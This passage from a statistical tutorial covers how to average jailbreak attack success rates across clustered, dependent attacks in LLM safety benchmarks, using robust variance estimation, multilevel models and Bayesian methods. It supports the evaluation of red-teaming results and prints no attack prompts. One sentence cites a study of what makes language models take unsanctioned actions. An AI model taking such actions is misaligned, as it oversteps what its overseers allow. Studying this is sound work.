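Here m is the number of attacks in the cluster, τ² is the variance between clusters, ω² is the variance of true rates within clusters, and v is the variance of the measurement error. If v is about the same for all attacks, the correlated-effects model gives the equal-cluster average (about 50% for family A), and the hierarchical model gives the equal-attack average (about 69%).

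So when cluster size is informative, a wrong working model can affect more than precision. Someone who runs the R package *robumeta* with its default settings gets correlated-effects weights and therefore the equal-cluster average, perhaps without realizing it. It is safer to choose the weights first and use RVE only for the standard error. The package accepts user-supplied weights.

Choosing a working model also gives analysts some freedom to pick the result they like. Pustejovsky and Tipton advise basing the choice on knowledge of how the data arose, preferably before the analysis begins, and not on comparing several models' results.

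### The covariance from shared requests

Benchmark developers have an advantage over most meta-analysts here. A meta-analyst sees only the published effects and usually has to assume a correlation between their errors. Pustejovsky and Tipton assumed 0.6 in their main example, a reanalysis of 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions, and then tried values from 0 to 0.95. A benchmark developer has the trial records, which show whether each attack succeeded on each request, and can calculate the covariance from them:

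covariance of two ASRs = (share of requests on which both succeed − product of the two ASRs) / number of requests

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 80 of 100 requests, and both succeed on 76 of those 100. If their successes were independent, both would succeed on about 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of requests. The excess is 0.76 − 0.64 = 0.12. The variance of a single attack's result on one request is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the correlation between the errors is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

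This correlation increases the standard error of the average of the two ASRs and decreases the standard error of their difference. Each ASR has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 2.8 points, but the correlation raises it to 3.7. The correlation lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.7 points to 2.8.

Published ASRs are not enough for this calculation, as with the share of requests broken, because two attacks at 80% could have any correlation between −0.25 and 1. Even complete records don't show whether a judge is equally lenient on every attack, because such leniency raises all the ASRs without affecting how the attacks differ from one another.

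Shared requests correlate the errors across clusters as well as within them. RVE cannot correct for the correlation across clusters by itself, because the sandwich formula assumes that clusters are independent. If an easy list raises every ASR by 5 points, the residuals stay the same, so the robust standard error does not reflect this shared error.

The trial records also give the standard error that comes from the choice of requests. For each request, the developer calculates the share of attacks that succeeded, using the same weights as in the average, and then divides the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of requests. In the example with two attacks, the share is 1 for 76 requests, 0.5 for eight and 0 for 16, which again gives 3.7 points. Adding the square of this standard error to the robust variance covers both sources of uncertainty, but the sum is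 slightly too large because the residuals already contain some of the same noise. Clustering by request and by attack at the same time is more exact.

### Corrections for a small number of clusters

With few clusters, the basic sandwich formula tends to give standard errors that are too small, because each attack's residual is measured from an average that the attack itself helped determine. A large cluster pulls the average toward itself, so its residuals are small. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) reports that the bias depends on the number of clusters and tends to be worse when clusters differ in size.

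They compare four versions of the formula. CR0 is the basic one. CR1 multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. This correction is rough because it treats all clusters alike, and the corrected variance is usually still too small. CR3 is close to the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the estimate moves. It tends to overcorrect. CR2 lies in between. It adjusts each cluster's residuals so that the variance estimate is exactly right on average if the working model is true.

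For an average with equal weights, and a working model in which all attacks are independent, CR2 divides each cluster's squared sum of residuals by 1 − m/n, where m/n is the cluster's share of the attacks. Under that working model, the sum of residuals for a cluster with three quarters of the attacks has only one quarter of the variance it would have if the residuals were measured from the true average, so CR2 multiplies the squared sum by four. For a cluster with one percent of the attacks, the correction is negligible.

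Robust variance estimation is designed to avoid assumptions about dependence, but its correction needs a working model. Pustejovsky and Tipton compare this model to scaffolding that falls away when there are enough data. Its influence shrinks as the number of clusters grows, and in simulations CR2 has performed well even when the working model was wrong. With very few clusters, however, the correction depends heavily on the working model.

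The confidence interval also needs correcting, because a robust variance estimated from a handful of clusters is itself uncertain. The usual interval of about two standard errors on each side is therefore too narrow. Using a t-distribution widens it, with degrees of freedom that reflect how much information went into the variance estimate. The 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors to each side with four degrees of freedom, 4.3 with two and 12.7 with one.

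The simplest choice for an average is G − 1 degrees of freedom. The Satterthwaite method calculates them from the data's structure instead:

degrees of freedom = 2 / (coefficient of variation of the variance estimate)²

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the variance estimate divided by its mean, both calculated under the working model. For an average, the resulting degrees of freedom are G − 1 when all clusters have the same size and lower, sometimes much lower, when one cluster dominates.

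*Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (Tipton, 2015) tested six corrected estimators in two simulation studies. The best one adjusted both the residuals and the degrees of freedom. The paper also found that the degrees of freedom can be low even with many studies, because they depend on the predictors in the regression. *Meta-analysis with cluster-robust variance estimation* (Pustejovsky) gives an example from research on preventing school dropout. The data contain 152 independent studies, but a test of whether the results depend on who evaluated the program has fewer than 17 degrees of freedom, because one of the four evaluator categories contains only a few results. Similarly, a benchmark with a hundred clusters could have very little information about a family that contains three of them.

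Fisher and Tipton warn that the Satterthwaite approximation is reliable only above four degrees of freedom. For an average, this means at least six clusters if they are all the same size, and more if they are not.

### Family A, step by step

Family A has three clusters. One is the template, with six attacks, and the other two are single attacks with ASRs of 40% and 30%. The equal-attack average is 68.75%. As before, the example leaves out measurement error.

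1. **Independent attacks.** The standard deviation of the eight ASRs is 21.1 points. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 7.5.
2. **Residuals by cluster.** The six template attacks lie between 7.25 and 15.25 points above the average, and their residuals add up to 67.5. The single attacks have residuals of −28.75 and −38.75.
3. **Uncorrected sandwich (CR0).** The squares of these three sums are 4,556, 827 and 1,502, for a total of 6,884. Dividing by 8² gives a variance of 107.6 and a standard error of 10.4.
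4. **The factor G/(G − 1) (CR1).** With three clusters the factor is 1.5, which raises the standard error to 12.7.
5. **CR2.** The template has six of the eight attacks, so its square is divided by 1 − 6/8 and becomes four times as large. For the single attacks, the divisor is 1 − 1/8. The total rises to 20,886, and the standard error is 18.1.
6. **Degrees of freedom.** The Satterthwaite formula gives 1.3.

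The uncorrected formula underestimates the variance of the mean even in the most favorable case, where all eight attacks are independent. Its estimate would then average only 41% of the true variance, and multiplying by G/(G − 1) would raise this to 61%. CR2's estimate would equal the true variance on average, because its working model here assumes independence.

But the template attacks are clearly not independent. If they all deviated from the overall average by the same amount, this version of CR2 would capture only 44% of the variance. CR2 with a working model that assumes this perfect correlation gives a standard error of 28. The next table shows how much each version of the formula enlarges the squared sums from step 2.

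| Method | Factor for the template | Factor for each single attack | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR0 | 1 | 1 | 10.4 |
| CR1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| CR2, all attacks independent | 4 | 1.14 | 18.1 |
| CR2, template attacks perfectly correlated | 10.7 | 0.74 | 28.0 |
| CR3 | 16 | 1.31 | 34.4 |

With dozens of clusters of similar size, all five rows would be nearly the same. Here they differ by a factor of more than three, and we cannot tell from the data which one to use.

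The jackknife shows most directly why one large cluster has this effect. Leaving out the attack with 40% raises the average from 68.75% to 72.9%, and leaving out the one with 30% raises it to 74.3%. Leaving out the template lowers it to 35%. The average therefore depends mostly on whether the benchmark includes this template, and it has only one template from which to judge how much templates vary.

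The low degrees of freedom have the same cause. Three clusters allow two independent comparisons. The first is between the template and the two single attacks, and the second is between the two single attacks. If both contributed equally to the variance estimate, there would be two degrees of freedom. Under the working model, however, the first is expected to contribute 6.86 parts out of eight and the second 1.14, so the degrees of freedom are 8² / (6.86² + 1.14²) = 1.3. The standard error of 18.1 comes almost entirely from the 45-point gap between the template's average of 80% and the other attacks' average of 35%.

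With 1.3 degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 7.3 standard errors to each side, or about 130 percentage points, which is more than the entire scale from 0 to 100%. The ordinary formula gives an interval from 51% to 86%, which looks informative but assumes that the eight attacks are independent. The wider interval shouldn't be taken literally either, because the Satterthwaite approximation becomes unreliable below four degrees of freedom, and 1.3 is far below that. Three clusters this uneven therefore cannot show how well attacks like those in family A work on average.

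Adding more variants of the template would not help. Four more at 80% would lower the ordinary standard error from 7.5 to 5.1, but the CR2 standard error would only drop from 18.1 to 16, and the degrees of freedom would fall to 1.2. Attacks from new papers would help much more. For example, including the four single attacks of family B gives a standard error of 15.5 with 3 degrees of freedom for the average of all twelve attacks. The degrees of freedom are still below the limit, but the earlier clustered standard error of 11.5 for the same average was clearly too small.

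### The cluster wild bootstrap

Joshi, Pustejovsky and Beretvas (2022), in *Cluster Wild Bootstrapping to Handle Dependent Effect Sizes in Meta-Analysis*, examined another option for small numbers of clusters. A bootstrap generates many artificial datasets from the real one and uses them to find out how a test statistic varies by chance. The wild version works as follows:

1. Fit the model under the assumption that the effect in question is zero, and calculate the residuals.
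2. For each cluster, flip a coin. Depending on the outcome, either keep all of the cluster's residuals or reverse all their signs.
3. Add these residuals back to the model's predictions, fit the full model to the new data and calculate the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,999 times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics that are larger than the real one.

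Because residuals in a cluster change sign together, the artificial data keep the dependence within clusters. Joshi and colleagues found in simulations that the method controlled the false positive rate. It also detected real effects more often than a test based on CR2, especially when testing several coefficients at once.

The bootstrap does not solve the problem for family A either, because three clusters allow only eight combinations of kept and reversed signs. Two of these (all signs kept and all signs reversed) reproduce a statistic of the original size. If ties count against the finding, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, however large the effect. With seven clusters, the minimum is 0.016.

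### False positives with and without correction

Simulations show how much these corrections matter. The researcher generates data with a known true effect, such as zero, and counts how often a test wrongly rejects that value. A test at the usual significance level should do so 5% of the time.

In *An assessment of statistical methods for nonindependent data in ecological meta-analyses*, Song, Peacor and colleagues (2020) simulated meta-analyses of 20 papers, with 5,000 runs for each set of conditions. They varied the average number of results per paper from 1.5 to 15.5 and the correlation between results from the same paper from 0 to 0.9. With an average of 15.5 results per paper, a standard analysis that ignored the dependence had a false positive rate of 24% to 35% at a correlation of only 0.1, and 64% to 73% at a correlation of 0.9.

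The error rate of RVE with small-sample corrections stayed close to 5% whenever the results were dependent. When the results were independent, it was sometimes below 5%, so RVE was less likely to detect real effects. A multilevel model with random effects for papers and for results had error rates between 5% and 8%. Averaging the results within each paper and then analyzing the averages worked about as well as RVE. Picking one result per paper at random also kept the error rate correct, but it discarded information, and in one setting its estimates varied more than twice as much as those of the multilevel model.

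Song and colleagues looked at overall averages, while *Assessing meta-regression methods for examining moderator relationships with dependent effect sizes* (López-López, Van den Noortgate and colleagues, 2017) covers regressions with one predictor. The simulated meta-analyses had 5 to 80 studies, with an average of two, four or eight results per study. Ignoring the dependence led to false-positive rates above 20% in most conditions when the predictor varied only between studies, and mostly above 10% when it varied within studies. A comparison of attack families resembles the first, more difficult case, because all variants of a template usually belong to the same family.

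For predictors that varied between studies, RVE's false positive rate stayed near 5% or slightly below it with the CR2 correction, but was too low, at about 3%, with the jackknife correction. RVE also had the widest confidence intervals and the lowest power, so it missed more real effects than the other methods. With five studies, the jackknife's intervals were 8.7 wide on average, although the real effect in those simulations was 0.2.

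López-López and colleagues also applied the methods to 870 results from 316 studies of programs against antisocial behavior. They tested whether the results differed in studies that had trouble carrying out the program. The difference was statistically significant with the standard method, but with RVE the p-value was above 0.10. The estimated difference was about twice as large with RVE (0.224 compared with 0.106), so it lost significance because the interval was wider.

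In *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression*, Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly (2022) found that CR2 performed less well in simulations of studies that each report up to two outcomes. Joint confidence regions for four coefficients should have contained the true values 95% of the time. With CR2, they did so only about 50% of the time with five studies, 70–80% with ten and 88–91% with forty.

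These figures are consistent with the better results for CR2, because Welz and colleagues combined CR2 with an ordinary F-test instead of using Satterthwaite-type degrees of freedom. They had tried a version of the Satterthwaite approach for tests of several coefficients, but with five or fewer studies it often failed by giving negative degrees of freedom. Estimating four coefficients from five studies is also a severe test. Their results support Tipton's finding that correcting the residuals alone is not enough, and suggest that regressions on a small benchmark should be very simple.

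Pesaran and Xie showed in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (November 2026) that the relative bias of the usual robust variances shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of clusters. They propose an estimator whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G². In their simulations, it generally did better than the conventional and jackknife standard errors and about as well as the wild bootstrap and Bruce Hansen's new jackknife method, but no method was best in every experiment.

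Their analysis of comparisons between two groups of clusters is especially relevant to benchmarks. In these comparisons, the bias depends on the size of the smaller group. When one group had only two clusters, adding clusters to the other helped little, and if effects also varied strongly between clusters, none of the methods could detect a real difference. The new estimator can even give a negative variance if one group is very small. A benchmark with two templates from one family and fifty from another would therefore gain much more from adding a template to the small family than to the large one.

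## How does a multilevel model handle the same results?

A multilevel model estimates how similar related attacks are, whereas robust variance estimation corrects the standard error without doing so. The model uses this estimate to set the weights as well as the standard error, and for family A it lowers the average from 68.8% to 50.1%. It can also estimate a success rate for each cluster, and one version works directly on individual trials. However, it requires more assumptions than robust variance estimation, and most of them are hard to check with only a few clusters.

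### The three-level model

Van den Noortgate, López-López and colleagues (2013), in *Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes*, describe a model for studies that report several results. Applied to attacks, it is

yᵢⱼ = μ + cⱼ + aᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the measured ASR of attack i in cluster j, and μ is the overall average. The other three terms are independent random deviations with a mean of zero:

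- cⱼ is the cluster's deviation from the overall average. Its variance, τ², is large if some templates or papers are much more successful than others.
- aᵢⱼ is the attack's deviation from its cluster. Its variance, ω², is large if variants of the same template perform very differently.
- εᵢⱼ is the measurement error, with variance v. Analysts normally calculate v instead of estimating it. For an ASR of 80% on 100 independent requests, it is 80 × 20 / 100 = 16 squared percentage points.

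As with the intraclass correlation, the covariance between two attacks in the same cluster equals the variance between clusters, τ².

The average of m attacks from one cluster has variance τ² + (ω² + v)/m. The model weights each cluster average by the inverse of its variance:

weight of a cluster = 1 / [τ² + (ω² + v)/m]

Adding variants reduces only the second part of the variance, so the weight cannot exceed 1/τ². Van den Noortgate and colleagues note that a study with 20 results does not contribute 20 times as much as a study with one.

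In tests on 432,000 simulated datasets, each with 30 or 60 studies and two or five outcomes per study, the multilevel model's 90% confidence intervals contained the true average about 90% of the time in almost all conditions. With five outcomes correlated at 0.8, the intervals from a standard analysis that ignored the dependence typically contained it only 65% to 75% of the time. The standard analysis also had a false positive rate of up to 36%, when it should have been 10%.

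The model did well even though it wrongly assumes that measurement errors are independent. The simulated outcomes came from the same participants, so their errors were correlated. In one example, the covariance between the true effects was 0.006 and the covariance between the errors was 0.032. The model estimated a between-study variance (τ²) of 0.038, the sum of the two. The average and its standard error were still correct, but τ² no longer measured only true differences between studies.

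Van den Noortgate and colleagues simulated at least 30 studies, because the multilevel literature often treats 30 as the minimum, and gave every study the same number of outcomes. Their follow-up, *Meta-analysis of multiple outcomes* (2014), let the number of outcomes vary. *Modelling approaches for meta-analyses with dependent effect sizes in ecology and evolution*, by Williams, Yang and colleagues, reports that both simulation studies found unbiased averages and valid intervals. Neither result covers a family with only three clusters.

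### Estimating the variances for family A

With so little data, the calculation fits on a few lines. As before, the example leaves out measurement error, so v is zero.

1. **Variance within clusters.** Only the template has more than one attack. Its six ASRs have a variance of 8, so ω² = 8.
2. **Variance between clusters.** The cluster averages are 80%, 40% and 30%, and their variance is 700. Differences between attacks in the same cluster account for a little of this, namely the average of 8/6, 8 and 8, or 5.8. Subtracting it gives τ² = 694.
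3. **Weights.** The template gets a weight of 1/(694 + 8/6) and each single attack gets 1/(694 + 8). The template's share of the total is 33.5%.
4. **Average and standard error.** The weighted average is 50.1%. The standard error is the square root of 1 divided by the sum of the weights, which is 15.3 points.

Steps 1 and 2 use the method of moments, which matches the variances in the data to those the model implies. Most software instead uses restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the data most probable while accounting for the average also being an estimate. Here it gives practically the same values.

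The next table shows how the average depends on τ² when ω² stays at 8.

| Variance between clusters (τ²) | Intraclass correlation | Template's share of the weight (%) | Average of family A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 68.8 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 66 | 64.6 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 46 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 35 | 50.6 |
| 694 | 0.99 | 34 | 50.1 |

The model gives the equal-attack average when τ² is zero and moves towards the equal-cluster average of 50% as τ² grows. If an analyst fits a separate multilevel model for each target model in a benchmark, τ² may be large for one target and small for another. The same attacks then get different weights, and part of the difference between the two targets' averages comes from the weights.

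Three cluster averages are too few to estimate τ² precisely. If cluster deviations follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 14 to 166 points, although a standard deviation above 50 is impossible for percentages. Within this range, the standard deviation barely affects the overall average, but it does affect that average's standard error. With a standard deviation of 14 points, the overall average would be 50.3% and its standard error about 8 points instead of 15.

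The usual confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) explain in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that the standard random-effects method treats the estimated τ² as the true value, so its intervals are often too narrow when there are few studies. For family A, two standard errors on each side give an interval from about 20% to 80%. A t-distribution with two degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty and gives an interval from −16% to 116%.

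The estimate of τ² can also be zero. If the cluster averages are close together, the subtraction in step 2 gives a negative number, which software replaces with zero. The model then treats all attacks as independent. With few clusters this can easily happen by chance, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the clustering does not matter.

### Partial pooling

A multilevel model also estimates the success rate of each cluster. It could give all clusters the overall average, or give each cluster its own average. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

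estimate for a cluster = μ + k × (cluster average − μ), where k = τ² / [τ² + (ω² + v)/m]

The factor k lies between 0 and 1, so every estimate moves toward the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Family A has hardly any shrinkage because its clusters differ so much that the others are of little help in estimating any one of them. For a single attack k is 0.99, and the cluster whose only attack has an ASR of 30% gets an estimate of 30.2%.

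Shrinkage matters more when clusters are similar. Suppose τ² and ω² are both 50, v is 25 and the overall average is 50%. A cluster of six attacks that average 30% has a k of 0.8 and an estimate of 34%, while a cluster with a single attack at 30% has a k of 0.4 and an estimate of 42%.

A single low result could reflect a weak cluster, an attack that is weak for its cluster, or measurement error. The data cannot show which, so the model divides the 20-point gap in proportion to the variances. It attributes 8 points to the cluster, 8 to the attack and 4 to measurement error. Its best prediction for another attack from the same paper is therefore 42%, and its best estimate of the tested attack's true rate is 34%.

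This division assumes that ω² is the same in every cluster. In family A, the value of 8 comes entirely from one template whose variants perform almost identically. Attacks within each of the other two papers might vary much more, but each paper contributes only one attack, so that variation can't be estimated. Many benchmarks consist largely of single-attack clusters, so their estimates of ω² depend on the few papers or templates with several attacks.

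### A logistic model for individual trials

The three-level model starts from ASRs, so like RVE it misses the error that all clusters share because they use the same requests. A model for the individual trials can include the requests explicitly:

log-odds of success = μ + paper + attack + target model + request + (attack × target model)

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%. Each term after μ is a random deviation with its own variance. The paper deviation corresponds to cⱼ. An analyst who clusters attacks differently, for instance by the similarity of the attacks' texts, can replace it with a deviation for those clusters. The request deviation is high for requests on which most attacks succeed.

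Each attack belongs to a paper, but all the attacks use the same list of requests. Statisticians therefore call the attack and request effects crossed, or cross-classified. *The application of meta-analytic (multi-level) models with multiple random effects* (Fernández-Castilla, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2020) reviews the use of cross-classified models in meta-analysis, along with models that have up to five nested levels.

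The last term is the interaction between attack and target model. Without it, the multilevel model would treat an attack's strength relative to other attacks as the same on every target, which is unrealistic because developers train their models against particular attacks. Omitting the interaction would also make the standard errors too small, since 100 requests tried with one attack on one target would count as nearly independent evidence about how that attack compares with others. If a developer has trained a target to recognize a template, all variants of the template will fail on that target together, so the multilevel model also needs an interaction between paper and target model.

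NIST used models of this kind, which it calls generalized linear mixed models, to analyze 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one task they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more between questions. If testers try each request several times, they can use the same analysis to distinguish an attack that always succeeds on the same half of the requests from one that succeeds on every request half the time.

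#### Success rates of 0% and 100%

An analyst could also convert each ASR to log-odds and average those. This fails for an attack that never succeeds, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. The usual fix is to add a small number, such as 0.5, to the counts of successes and failures. For an attack with no successes in 100 trials, adding 0.5 gives log-odds of −5.3, and adding 0.1 gives −6.9. Averaging these log-odds with those of an attack that succeeds on half of the requests, then converting back to a percentage, gives 6.6% with 0.5 and 3.1% with 0.1.

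ASRs of 0% and 100% also cause problems in the three-level model, because the formula for v gives a measurement error of zero. The logistic model uses the probability of the observed counts, so it needs neither a correction nor a separate error variance. For instance, an attack with a true success rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of failing on all 100 requests, so a result of 0 out of 100 suggests that the rate is low but not necessarily zero.

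#### Why the average log-odds is not the average ASR

The parameter μ describes a typical attack on a typical request, and converting it to a percentage does not give the average ASR. For example, two attacks with ASRs of 50% and 99% have an average ASR of 74.5%, but their average log-odds are 2.3, which corresponds to 91%.

The gap grows with the variances. Suppose μ is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%, and the random deviations have a total variance of 4. The average success probability is then about 22%, because an upward deviation raises the probability by more percentage points than an equal downward deviation lowers it. A total variance of 4 is realistic, since the variance between prompts alone was 3.67 in the study of multimodal models mentioned earlier.

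To report an average ASR, the analyst should use the multilevel model to predict the probability of success for every combination of attack, request and target model, and then average these predictions. This also lets the analyst choose the averaging weights separately from the weights the multilevel model uses for estimation.

### A beta-binomial model for few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of language models should not use standard confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent results approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. If a model gets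 every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point.

For small datasets of clustered questions, neither the ordinary standard error nor Miller's clustered version gave intervals with the right coverage. Only a Bayesian method did so at all sample sizes. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The central 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval.

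Their model for clustered questions has three parts:

- The overall success rate θ can be anything from 0% to 100%, with all values equally likely beforehand.
- Each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. (A beta distribution only produces values between 0 and 1.) A parameter d controls how close the clusters' rates are to θ.
- Given a cluster's rate, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, as with independent tosses of a biased coin.

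The number of successes in a cluster then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the intraclass correlation between trials in the same cluster is 1/(1 + d). To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and resample the pairs according to these weights.

If we treat the three clusters' success rates in family A as exact, this model gives an average of about 50%, with a 95% credible interval from roughly 22% to 79%. The next table compares this estimate with the earlier results.

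| Analysis of family A | Average (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks | 68.8 | 51 to 86 |
| Three-level model, normal distribution | 50.1 | 20 to 80 |
| Three-level model, t-distribution | 50.1 | −16 to 116 |
| Beta-binomial model | 50 | 22 to 79 |

The beta-binomial interval has the advantage of staying within the possible range, but it is narrower than the interval from the t-distribution partly because the prior for d limits how much clusters can plausibly differ. This prior also favors strong correlation, with a 63% probability that the intraclass correlation is above 0.5 and less than 2% that it is below 0.2. Such a prior may suit variants of a template, but probably not attacks that share only a paper.

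Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior by drawing the true θ from distributions that favored low, middling or high scores while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. Coverage for clustered questions stayed close to ideal. However, these checks changed only the distribution of θ, not that of d, the parameter that describes the dependence. They write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, and they compare their model only with uncorrected standard errors. It is therefore unclear how the model would have done against CR2 with adjusted degrees of freedom.

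### HiBayES and the choice of prior

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a more general framework from the UK AI Security Institute, combines multilevel logistic models with Bayesian estimation and provides software for fitting them. It can include as many levels as the data have, such as questions within benchmarks within subject areas.

In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all questions is about 78% because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two areas. They say that the simple average overestimates performance, but it is the correct figure for someone who wants to know what share of this question set Claude can answer.

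Another example is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted each task about ten times, and on most tasks it either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly because its success rates cluster around a typical value. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model here too, with a separate success rate for each task. Repeated attempts at the same harmful request could well produce a similar pattern, with an attack succeeding nearly always on some requests and almost never on others.

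Other researchers have started to use the framework. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studied which of twelve factors make language models more likely to take unsanctioned actions. It used the HiBayES software to fit a logistic model with a separate intercept for each pair of language model and environment, which is comparable to letting each attack have its own success rate on each target model. Each analysis fitted a single effect per factor, shared by all pairs.

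With only a few clusters, the prior for the variance between them can determine the result. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of the probability on a standard deviation between areas below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. The two areas ended up 1.8 apart on the log-odds scale. Because there were thousands of questions, the data easily outweighed the prior in estimating each area's success rate.

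Three clusters are too few to outweigh the prior on how much clusters vary. In family A, the standard deviation of the clusters' log-odds is about 1.2, but a simple normal model with this prior would estimate it at only about 0.4. The 95% interval for a typical cluster would then be 40% to 62%. With the same data and a prior ten times as wide, the interval is 19% to 83%. Someone who saw only the first interval would think that family A had been measured fairly precisely.

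Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that priors give analysts some freedom, but point out that others can criticize a stated prior. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone and checks whether they look realistic. For attacks, simulating from the narrow prior would produce templates with nearly identical success rates, which is a good reason to reject that prior. Running the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior would also show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

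A prior on the variance between clusters can be better than an estimate of zero. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI systems grade short answers, used crossed random effects for models, studies and types of training. Its most detailed statistical model had many parameters compared with the number of studies, so the analysis included a Bayesian version to avoid the overconfidence that results when variances are estimated at zero. A prior that gives little probability to variances very close to zero keeps the model from treating related attacks as independent just because a few clusters happened to look alike.

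### Choosing between the two methods

Both methods assume that clusters are independent unless the model includes something that connects them, such as shared requests. A multilevel model must also describe the dependence correctly. The three-level version assumes that variances are equal in all clusters and that deviations are roughly normal. If these assumptions hold, the model uses the data efficiently and provides estimates for individual clusters. RVE doesn't require a correct description of the dependence, but it needs enough clusters to estimate from their residuals how much the average varies. In the simulations by Song and colleagues described earlier, the multilevel model produced slightly too many false positives, while RVE was sometimes too cautious.

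The two methods can give different averages even when both work as intended. In *A matter of emphasis*, Pustejovsky (2022) reanalyzed 99 results from 26 studies on whether action video games improve cognitive performance. The estimated effect was 0.33 with the hierarchical-effects weights of RVE, 0.62 with the correlated-effects weights and 0.55 with a multilevel model. The studies contributed between 1 and 24 results each, and those with many results tended to find smaller effects. In family A, by contrast, the largest cluster has the highest ASRs.

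Pustejovsky compared this with a collection of 1,333 results from 137 studies of brief alcohol interventions. The number of results per study varied even more, from 1 to 108, but had no clear relationship with effect size. All the estimates lay between 0.11 and 0.15. He concludes that the working model affects the average in such an analysis only if clusters differ in size and their results are related to their size. An analyst can check both conditions in a benchmark by plotting cluster size against cluster ASR. If the two are related, the analyst first has to choose which average to estimate.

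A simpler option is to average the attacks in each cluster and analyze only the averages. For family A, this gives 50% with a standard error of 15.3 points, almost exactly the result of the three-level model. Pustejovsky and Chen (2024) explain why such results agree in *Equivalencies Between Ad Hoc Strategies and Multivariate Models for Meta-Analysis*. They prove that averaging by study and then applying a standard model is exactly equivalent to fitting certain multivariate models to all the individual results, and that the equivalence extends to RVE.

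The reason is clearest when all attacks in a cluster have the same true success rate. Their average then contains all the cluster's information about μ and τ², and the remaining differences between the attacks are only measurement error. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to estimate an overall ASR, and it is much easier to explain than a multilevel model. Its main drawback is that the analyst can no longer study differences within clusters, such as the effect of an attack's settings.

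Analysts can combine a multilevel model with RVE by using the first as the working model for the second. The multilevel model then supplies the weights and RVE supplies the standard error, which stays valid even if the model is wrong, provided there are enough clusters. For family A, the model's own standard error and the robust one with the CR2 correction are both 15.3 points. This agreement is not much reassurance, because both numbers come from the spread of the same three cluster averages.

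Combining a multilevel model with robust standard errors works less well when the random effects are crossed. Williams and colleagues simulated ecological meta-analyses in which the same species appeared in several studies. When they added robust standard errors clustered by study to a model with random effects for species, the confidence intervals became too narrow. The robust formula assumes that studies are independent, but shared species make their results dependent. They report that no statistical theory yet covers robust standard errors clustered by several factors at once in such models, and they advise against the combination.

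Individual trials from a jailbreak benchmark have the same structure, with requests and target models in place of species, so relying on the random effects in the logistic model is safer for them. For a table of ASRs on a single target model, a three-level model with robust standard errors is a good default if there are enough clusters. The analyst can add the uncertainty from the choice of requests separately.

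## What should count as a cluster?

Robust variance estimation and multilevel models both require the analyst to define the clusters first, and that choice can greatly affect how dependent the attacks appear. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested look almost independent when grouped by paper, but not when all the ciphers form one cluster.

The results can only partly settle what should count as a cluster. In an early version of their paper, Abadie and colleagues call the level of clustering a substantive question that data alone cannot answer. For a benchmark, it helps to ask which attacks would have been left out together if someone else had compiled it. Developers who go through the literature and implement every attack in each paper are sampling papers, while those who copy popular prompts from an online forum are more likely to pick up several versions of one template, whoever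 posted them.

### Six ways to group attacks

| Unit | Dependence it captures | Dependence it misses | Where to put an attack that fits two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Shared ideas, settings and code | The same template in another paper | The paper that introduced the attack |
| Research group | Habits and ideas that carry over between papers | Ideas that other groups borrow | The group that wrote the attack |
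| Template | Nearly identical text, and defenses trained against it | Different texts that work the same way | The template that supplies most of the text |
| Mechanism | Weaknesses in one kind of defense | Shared authors, code and settings | The mechanism the attack cannot work without |
| Component | Parts that otherwise different attacks reuse | Different parts with the same effect | No single cluster; measure the overlap |
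| Line of descent | Gradual copying and modification | Independent inventions of the same idea | Its closest ancestor |

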